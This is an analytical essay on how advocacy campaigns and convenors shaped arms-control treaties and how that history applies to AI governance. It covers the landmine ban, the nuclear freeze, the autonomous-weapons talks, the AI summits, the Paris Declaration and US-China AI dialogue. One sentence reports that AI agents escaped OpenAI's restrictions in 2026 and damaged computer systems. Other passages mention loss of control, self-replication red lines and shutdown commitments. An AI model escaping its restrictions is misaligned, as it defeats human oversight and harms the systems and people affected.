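Most causes never win over even one government. Since the early 1990s, campaigners have won bans on several weapons but ignored at least as many comparable ones. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, attributed much of the difference to decisions inside a few highly connected organisations, which in arms control include Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). If these organisations decline a cause, governments and smaller groups seldom hear much about it.

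Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, held focus groups with practitioners to learn how advocacy organisations choose causes. When judging particular causes, participants talked mostly about the issue itself and relations among the organisations in their network, and much less about the promoter's talents. According to E-IR's *Review* of Carpenter's book on the subject, it helps if a cause has an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, emotional appeal and a credible solution.

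These criteria do not fully explain the choices. In *The Politics of Advocacy*, published in World Politics Review, Carpenter asked why campaigners set out to ban robotic weapons that did not yet exist rather than armed drones or depleted uranium shells. A small group of academics had been warning about such robots since 2009, with little effect. Human Rights Watch took up the cause in November 2012, and an international coalition launched its campaign in April 2013. Other researchers give more weight to the careers and professional contacts of individual campaigners, but in this case Human Rights Watch's decision evidently mattered a great deal.

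### The landmine campaign

Landmines met all of Carpenter's criteria. An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close, sometimes decades after a war has ended. In 1991 Red Cross surgeons described the injuries in the *British Medical Journal*. The ICRC later estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians.

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, with Jody Williams as coordinator. It grew to more than 1,000 groups in about 60 countries. Also in October 1992, the United States suspended exports of anti-personnel mines, on the initiative of Senator Patrick Leahy. Belgium outlawed the weapon altogether in 1995.

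Armies argued that they needed landmines to protect their troops. The ICRC, which had called for a ban in 1994, asked a retired British military engineer to test this claim. His 1996 study of 26 conflicts since 1940 found that mines had seldom made much difference to the result. Dozens of military officers endorsed it. The study was probably the campaign's most useful piece of expertise, because it gave defence ministries a reason to think they would lose little from a ban.

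Governments were meanwhile discussing mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In May 1996 they tightened the existing rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa in October. Fifty took part fully and another 24 sent observers. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most of them by inviting them back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997.

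Austria wrote the first draft of the mine ban treaty, and campaigners and the ICRC commented on it and sat in on the talks. Diana, Princess of Wales, drew wide publicity when she walked through a minefield in Angola in January 1997. That spring, voters in Britain and France elected new governments that backed the ban. Both countries had produced mines, so their support counted for more than that of countries with nothing to give up.

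The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a delay, a right to withdraw in wartime and permission to keep certain mines that protect anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia and China did not join either. The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It gives members four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, although they can ask for more time to clear them.

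The treaty took effect in March 1999. It has no permanent inspectorate, so the campaigners do some of the monitoring themselves and publish an annual report, the *Landmine Monitor*. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Recorded casualties worldwide fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, before new wars pushed them up again.

The stigma also had some effect in countries outside the treaty. Human Rights Watch wrote to 47 American companies that had made mines or their components, and 17 promised to stop. The American armed forces have hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. But Russia has laid them widely in Ukraine, the United States agreed in 2024 to supply them to the Ukrainian army, and several European members have since left the treaty.

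### Nuclear weapons: a treaty and a protest movement

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons modelled itself closely on the landmine campaign. It emphasised what a nuclear explosion does to people, worked with sympathetic governments such as Austria and Mexico, and supported negotiations in which no state had a veto. In July 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and only the Netherlands voted against. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and now has more than 70 members.

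None of the nine nuclear-armed states negotiated or joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Nearly two-thirds of the world's governments had voted for it, far more than the third that Finnemore and Sikkink regarded as the tipping point for a norm to spread, but the norm did not spread to the states whose participation mattered most. Most of the treaty's members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas Britain, France and Italy gave up mines they had made themselves when they joined the mine ban treaty.

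Supporters expect the stigma to work slowly, through investors and public opinion in nuclear states and their allies. A little evidence supports this. The large Dutch pension fund ABP said in 2018 that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including internationally. But no government is known to have dismantled a warhead because of the treaty.

The American nuclear freeze movement relied more on voters. In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 as many as a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. Ten states held referendums on the freeze that year, and it passed in nine. In May 1983 the House of Representatives voted 278 to 149 for a nonbinding resolution supporting the freeze, but the Senate rejected the idea.

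President Ronald Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze, and in 1984 he won 49 of 50 states against a candidate who supported it. But in 1987 he signed the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. One piece of evidence is that Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later said the White House had seen the freeze as a serious threat to congressional support for new weapons and to the president's re-election.

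Other historians point out that Reagan already hated nuclear weapons. He proposed eliminating the missiles in November 1981, before the American movement reached its peak, though after very large protests in Europe. A NATO exercise in November 1983 that alarmed Soviet officials may also have changed his outlook. Most importantly, no treaty was possible until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and made concessions that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. The movement therefore probably had more effect on Reagan's public tone and willingness to negotiate than on the treaty itself. If so, protest prepared the American government to take the opportunity that Gorbachev's arrival created.

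### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva conference

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that began work in 2013, wants binding rules on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It quickly got the issue onto governments' agenda, and they first discussed it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks.

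António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. The CCW's review conference in Geneva that November was the obvious occasion to start them. In August, the ICRC (2026) had published a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

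The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was sufficient. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

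Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at around two in the morning on the final night, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, that phrase was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no authority to agree to negotiations of any kind, which is the tied-hands tactic that Putnam described. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

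Officials viewed the result more favorably. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that some would see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts do have to produce a text, but any member can still block its adoption, and armies may come to depend on these weapons while the talks continue.

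The 98 states make up about half of the UN's members, but some are only open to negotiation, which is weaker support than joining a treaty. Their support did not persuade the main military powers. Supporters could now negotiate outside the CCW, as Canada did with landmines, but the United States and Russia would then be free to stay out.

### The campaigns on AI

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation founded in 2014 to reduce risks from powerful technologies, organised two of the main public appeals on AI. The Center for AI Safety, also American, organised another. The French Center for AI Safety and two partners led the call for red lines.

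| Date | Appeal | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000 |
| May 2023 | *Statement on AI Risk* | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Hundreds of experts and executives |
| September 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | International limits by the end of 2026 | Over 200 people and 70 organisations at launch |
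| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | A ban until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it | Over 100,000 by the end of 2025 |

No leading company paused in 2023. The statement on extinction, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, had more visible effects. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September and proposed an international panel to advise on AI. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to it publicly and announced the Bletchley summit a week later. But Sunak had met the three executives shortly before the statement appeared and wanted Britain to lead in AI, so the summit might well have happened anyway.

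Maria Ressa, who presented the red lines call at the UN, now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, but governments are about to miss the call's deadline. The *Statement on Superintelligence* drew support from an unusually wide range of people, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama. Senator Sanders, whose bill would turn much of the statement's demand into law, had discussed the danger with Hinton at a public event in November 2025. The discussion plausibly influenced Sanders, though he might have acted anyway.

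Religious leaders have also joined in. The Vatican launched a set of ethical principles for AI in 2020, Pope Francis asked the G7 in 2024 to ban autonomous weapons, and Pope Leo XIV has called for urgent action on these weapons. In 1983, American Catholic bishops endorsed a halt to new nuclear weapons. They could reach conservative voters who distrusted the peace movement, and churches may be able to reach similar voters on AI.

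Campaigners on AI have also disagreed with each other, and Carpenter's focus groups suggest that this hinders them. Several well-known AI ethics researchers criticised the 2023 pause letter for dwelling on hypothetical dangers while companies were already harming workers and minorities. An organisation that agreed with them would have had little reason to endorse a campaign about extinction.

Opinion polls look more encouraging for campaigners. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in 2025, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. Gallup, a polling company with no stake in the campaign, found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed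 development.

A government facing an election cares more about how many people would change their vote over a policy than about how many support it. Suppose that 64 per cent of voters want a ban and 10 per cent oppose it, but only one supporter in fifty would switch parties over the issue, compared with one opponent in five. A government that agreed to the ban would gain about 1.3 per cent of the vote and lose 2 per cent. In the United States, the proposed nuclear freeze was popular in 1984, but Reagan, who opposed it, easily won re-election.

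### Industry lobbying

Companies have opposed some AI rules and helped to write others. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as inherently high-risk under the AI Act. The text the European Parliament approved did not classify them that way. Later that year, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models behind such systems. Mistral, a French developer, had lobbied for lighter rules with the help of a former French digital minister. The final law still placed binding duties on developers of the most capable models.

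The three governments also wanted European AI companies to catch up with American ones, so lobbying alone cannot explain their position. Mistral was lobbying officials who already partly agreed with it. Campaigners have the same advantage when they work with sympathetic ministries, as the landmine campaign did in Canada.

In the United States, the contest over AI regulation has moved into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Such spending is the clearest threat to the campaigners' advantage in the polls, because it can make legislators fear a few donors more than many mildly worried voters.

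Well-funded industry lobbying does not always succeed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry had wanted the moratorium. State officials of both parties, child-safety groups and musicians had objected to it. Few of them were mainly concerned about catastrophe, which suggests that campaigners against catastrophic risk may do better in coalition with people who have other complaints about AI. However, a law written for such a coalition may barely cover the most dangerous systems.

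### What would have happened anyway

There is fairly strong evidence that the landmine campaign influenced governments, because the weak agreement of May 1996 gives some idea of what they would have done without it. A year later they had the same information about mines, but they also faced a deadline, a draft treaty and heavy publicity. But the campaign was lucky in its timing, because the Cold War had ended, elections had changed two important governments, and most NATO armies could manage without mines.

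A weapon's military value seems to matter more to a campaign's success than the rules of the forum. In October 1995, at the same review conference that failed to ban mines, governments agreed by consensus to ban laser weapons designed to blind people. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC had campaigned for the ban before any army had used such lasers widely. The United States, Russia and China eventually accepted it. So campaigners can win a ban without victims to cite, even when every great power takes part in the talks, if armies do not much want the weapon.

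Frontier AI differs from mines because governments and investors want it very badly. Its developers depend on it, whereas mines were a minor product for the companies that made them, as CFCs were for DuPont. Military planners also expect AI to improve almost everything they do. The ICRC's study convinced them that they would lose little by giving up mines, but no study could convince them of that about AI. A study showing that they could not control the most advanced systems might do more to persuade them, since a weapon that may attack its owner is less useful.

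The victims of an AI catastrophe are also still hypothetical. The agents that escaped OpenAI's restrictions in 2026 damaged computer systems, which gives campaigners no images of injured people to show. Campaigners can point to people AI has already harmed, for example through fraud or bad medical advice, but those harms are a better argument for consumer protection than for a limit on training.

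A landmine treaty is also useful without the great powers. If Cambodia and its neighbours stop laying mines and clear the old ones, fewer Cambodians lose their legs, even if Russia never joins. But a limit on frontier AI doesn't protect anyone from a system that a company builds in a country outside the agreement. Campaigners in smaller countries can still win useful measures, such as incident reporting or conditions on access to their markets, and their governments can put pressure on the leading powers.

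In China, independent groups cannot organise protests or run candidates against the leadership. Critics of the nuclear freeze made a similar point about the Soviet Union in the 1980s, complaining that Western marches put pressure only on Western governments, while Soviet police harassed and arrested members of Moscow's small independent peace group. Scientists had more success there. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists helped to bring about Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing in 1985. Chinese and Western AI researchers have met regularly since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Some of the Chinese participants advise their government, but there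 is no public evidence yet that the meetings have changed its policy.

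## Diplomacy: who convenes, in which forum, and with how many states

Campaigners and scientists can make governments want an agreement, but a convenor, usually a government or an international organisation, has to invite those governments to negotiate it. The convenor decides how many states to invite, how they will take decisions, whether to aim for a binding text, and whether to discuss AI alone or alongside other business. Canada got its landmine treaty partly by inviting only governments that favoured a ban. A convenor on frontier AI has less freedom to choose which states to invite, because an agreement without the United States and China would leave most of the danger in place.

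### What each choice gains and loses

Two powers can negotiate quickly and in private. An AI agreement between the United States and China would also cover the two countries that together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's top AI supercomputers, according to estimates cited by the UN's scientific panel. But it would depend on a single difficult relationship, and every other country would have to live with rules it had no part in writing. A small group of willing governments can write a more demanding text, but may leave out the states whose behaviour matters most. Talks open to every state avoid complaints of exclusion, but they are slower and usually produce a weaker result.

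A large forum produces a weaker text mainly when it works by consensus. Suppose that each state has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a given text and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them accept it is about 60 per cent for ten states, 32 per cent for 22 states, and one in 20,000 for the 193 members of the UN. Real governments influence one another, so the true odds are better, but a large forum that needs consensus still tends to settle on a text so mild that hardly anyone objects. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious programme.

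Under majority voting, a few opponents can't stop the others. The UN General Assembly voted to appoint its scientific panel on AI despite American opposition, whereas Russia and the United States could block a negotiating mandate on autonomous weapons in a forum that required consensus. But a state that loses the vote can stay out of the agreement.

A binding agreement is harder to abandon than a declaration, but governments take longer to negotiate it and tend to demand exemptions first. The Council of Europe's convention, for example, is formally binding but exempts most research on new models. Leaders can agree on a declaration in a day, and companies can sign it too.

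Tying AI to trade gives negotiators something to offer in return for restraint and lets them use existing officials and meetings. But a dispute over something else can then stop the safety talks. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan, although neither side had changed its position on nuclear weapons.

### The AI summits

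The hosts of the AI summits after Bletchley invited more governments and asked them to commit to less. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to define, before the next summit, the thresholds at which the risks from frontier models would become severe. China took part but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

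The governments' thresholds did not appear at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. France had broadened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. About 60 governments, including China's, signed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. A stronger text on security might therefore have persuaded the United Kingdom to sign, but it was very unlikely to persuade the United States.

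India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and focused on development and access to the technology. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration. But the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

| Text | Date | Governments | US | China |
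|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27 and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Nearly 90, counting organisations | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | 20 and the European Commission | No | No |
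| US-China agreement on a dialogue | September 2026 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Declaration | November 2026 | 9 | No | No |

The number of governments taking part roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, while catastrophic risk went from a main topic to a minor one. This shift happened partly because more governments took part, but also because each host chose its own theme and the American government changed in January 2025.

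### The United Nations

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, in the same resolution as the scientific panel. Governments, companies and campaigners met in Geneva in July 2026, and the next meeting is due in New York in 2027. The chairs write a summary of the discussion, so governments don't have to agree on a text. This avoids deadlock, but the meetings produce no new commitments. Like the panel, the Dialogue covers only non-military AI.

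The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, as it did in 2004 when it required all states to prevent terrorists from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto such a decision.

On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council on the risks of AI. That same week OpenAI called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing warnings about threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The briefing did not bind the Council, and the day before it President Trump had told the General Assembly that he would not accept an international scheme for governing AI. But the meeting let the company heads tell many governments at once, in public, that they wanted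 common testing standards, which made it harder to argue that only outsiders and campaigners were asking for them.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two days before that briefing, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They avoided the problem of reaching consensus by writing a short text and collecting signatures from leaders who agreed with it.

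The version on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland contains three requests, each to a different audience. In one, the signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. The signatories are partly asking this of themselves, because only governments can make such testing mandatory.

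The signatories ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. This access matters to poorer countries, and the signatories also say stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

The leaders' most ambitious request is that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. This resembles Wagman's idea of agreeing on warning signs in advance. But the leaders did not say who would choose the thresholds or what states would have to do once they had met. They also set no deadline and offered no money.

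Twenty-two leaders signed at first, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Eight of the countries are in the EU: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

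The group is unusually mixed, which makes it harder to dismiss the Call as a project of rich Western democracies. But it is weaker in AI, because the original list lacks the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and India. Other leaders can still add their names.

### The Paris Declaration

Some of the missing governments signed a different text seven weeks later. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that signed on 9 November. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

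| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | A common framework; developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious ones | Common categories, timely sharing and rapid alerts |
| New institution | Explore one that can set standards and enable verification | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
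| Shutting models down | Not mentioned | Developers install the means to do so, including during training |
| Harm across borders | Not mentioned | Governments accept that laws should make clear who is responsible |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments offer confidential channels |

The Paris signatories covered day-to-day risk management in much more detail. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public collection. They named loss of control as a danger and addressed the removal of safeguards from open-weight models. The shutdown promise is particularly relevant after the summer's incidents because it covers models that a company is still training or using only internally.

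The Paris signatories, however, went less far on institutions than the leaders who signed the Call. They were willing only to consider whether a mechanism would be useful and what it might cover. Many of the companies' promises are also easy to keep. Developers will support independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already works with outside testers may not have to change anything. There are no penalties, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the signatories keep their promises.

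Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed only the Paris Declaration. The other 15 countries and the European Commission signed only the Call. Neither text explains these differences, but there is little reason to see hostility in them, since the Paris signatories credited the Call with helping to prepare the ground for their own work. Some governments may not have received an invitation in time, and France may have preferred to lead its own initiative. The Paris text is also closer to what the United Kingdom asked for in February 2025, because it is more specific and treats security seriously.

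The main advantage of the Paris approach is the list of companies that signed. Nine governments obtained promises from companies whose home governments did not sign, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft from the United States, Black Forest Labs from Germany and Domyn from Italy. Google, Meta, SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) and all Chinese developers are missing from the list, so the companies that signed still have competitors that made no such promises.

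### From Beijing to Washington

The United States and China have come to discuss AI through their trade negotiators. Their one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had no second round. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed a Board of Trade to arrange tariff cuts, and the officials who carried out that plan also took up AI.

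Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent argued that cross-border activity calls for more openness between the two leading AI powers. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations.

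Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on its last day, 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both the next day. The Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The experts it quoted saw no breakthrough, but thought regular contact between officials could make the relationship depend less on the two presidents.

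The American and Chinese governments published slightly different versions of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The Americans announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet by November 2026, and the Chinese announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would next meet in November. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence", so the American name covers ordinary AI as well as systems that greatly exceed human abilities. The White House said China had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese government kept "AI" in its own English text.

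More importantly, the announcements did not define an incident. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian, gives the best indication of what Beijing hoped to settle in November. One aim was to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. The two sides would then decide which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that failed to report. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a voice in the discussion. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said the September talks had been too short for such details.

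Bessent described a similar but looser agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. He also spoke of a direct channel for serious incidents, which the governments had already agreed to set up. He did not propose limiting training or checking what the other side was building. Exchanging testing methods would not stop either government from racing, but it would still be worthwhile, because two governments that measure danger in the same way are more likely to notice it at the same time.

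### What happened in November

China was reluctant to confirm a date. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Two days before the presidents met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

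Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. There is no clear public sign that the AI dialogue met separately that month. Bessent had said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange. If so, they had very little time for the questions on Yuyuan Tantian's list.

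The one reported result concerned military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second is that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The difference is considerable because armed forces already use automated systems to shoot down incoming missiles, and the second version would not restrict those systems.

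Either version goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and did not mention AI.

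The September agreement produced a channel with no published rules, and the Shenzhen meeting produced an oral understanding with no published text. Both are even weaker commitments than a declaration. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and could discuss AI there.

### Why the chips stayed out

The most valuable thing the United States could offer China on AI is better access to chips, but neither announcement included chip controls. The Commerce Department tightened those controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. The new restrictions also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power.

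Bessent's remarks after the summit help to explain this. He sees the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. Someone who believes this will see the chip controls themselves as a safety measure, and won't want to trade them for promises about safety. The Nvidia H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. That suggests the United States has less to offer than it did, at least with the older chips.

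Another reason is that both governments wanted something to announce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who expected them to start with something easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. An incident channel is a similarly easy place to start on AI, because it requires neither side to slow down and, as the earlier example of incident reports showed, a state gains little by hiding an incident.

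Leaving chips out of the safety talks protected them from the most bitter dispute, but the talks still depend on trade relations. Bessent leads on both subjects, and the trade war truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the presidents don't extend it, officials may have no occasion or permission to keep discussing AI.

### What Washington rejects and what Beijing proposes

The United States objects to international bodies with authority over AI. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts to put AI under central international control, and its vote against the UN panel five months later was consistent with that position.

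President Trump's language about the danger changed several times in autumn 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later that month he agreed to the incident channel with Xi but was reluctant to add new guardrails because they might weaken American leadership. On 4 October he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence. By early November, according to Reuters, he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. In Shenzhen on 19 November he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

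These shifts are mostly about how serious the danger is and what the United States should do at home. Throughout, Trump was willing to make arrangements with Xi but not to accept rules from an international body. A convenor should probably give that consistency more weight than any single remark. It suggests that the administration would consider exchanging warnings with a few other governments, but not the institution that the Finnish and Norwegian leaders have in mind.

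China takes almost the opposite position on institutions. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the UN should have the central role in governing AI and that China was also ready to continue its dialogue with the United States (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, that would emphasize helping developing countries use the technology.

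Beijing objects to groups that leave it out. On 16 November, a reporter asked Mao Ning about an AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. Mao replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

China's position appears principled, but it is also convenient. Developing countries have most of the votes in the General Assembly, and many of them want the access to technology that China promises. As long as the United States blocks a strong UN body, China can support one without having to let inspectors into its data centres. China was not among the first to sign the Call, although its signatories wanted to build on existing international mechanisms through the members of the UN, which is close to what China says it wants. China may not have been asked in advance, but the text has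 remained open for signature. The Call's mention of verification is a more likely obstacle, if Chatham House is right that China fears exposing its models to outsiders.

### Can middle powers go first?

Some argue that middle powers can build a coalition that the leading powers later join, while others argue that such efforts will achieve little until the United States and China agree.

The history of nuclear weapons gives both views some support. Ireland proposed in 1958 that the UN should act against their spread, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for a treaty. After years of argument, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came within reach only when the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts in August 1967. Ireland had put the idea on the agenda, but the superpowers wrote most of the terms, which suited them well.

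Finland and Norway have done something like this before, when they and Sweden proposed worldwide controls on CFCs in 1983. The United States supported the part on spray cans, where it had already banned CFCs at home, so joining the Nordic coalition required little of it. The proposal did not persuade the United States to want deeper cuts. DuPont's change of position and American estimates of costs and benefits had much more influence on that decision.

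The timing in September 2026 counts against a large role for the Call so far. It appeared on 21 September, a day after Bessent announced the American proposal for an incident system, so the published text cannot have caused the proposal, though the leaders of middle powers may have said similar things in private beforehand. The American and Chinese system could also influence other countries, and Chen told the Associated Press that it might set a precedent for them.

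Those who would start with the United States and China are right about limits on frontier development. If every other country stopped training large models, about 90 per cent of the leading computing power would be unaffected. The number of signatures on a text, whether 20 or 98, does not change that. But the two powers are not close to agreeing on such limits, and waiting for them could take a long time. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, who worked on the study of ratification, told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes ambitious joint action very difficult.

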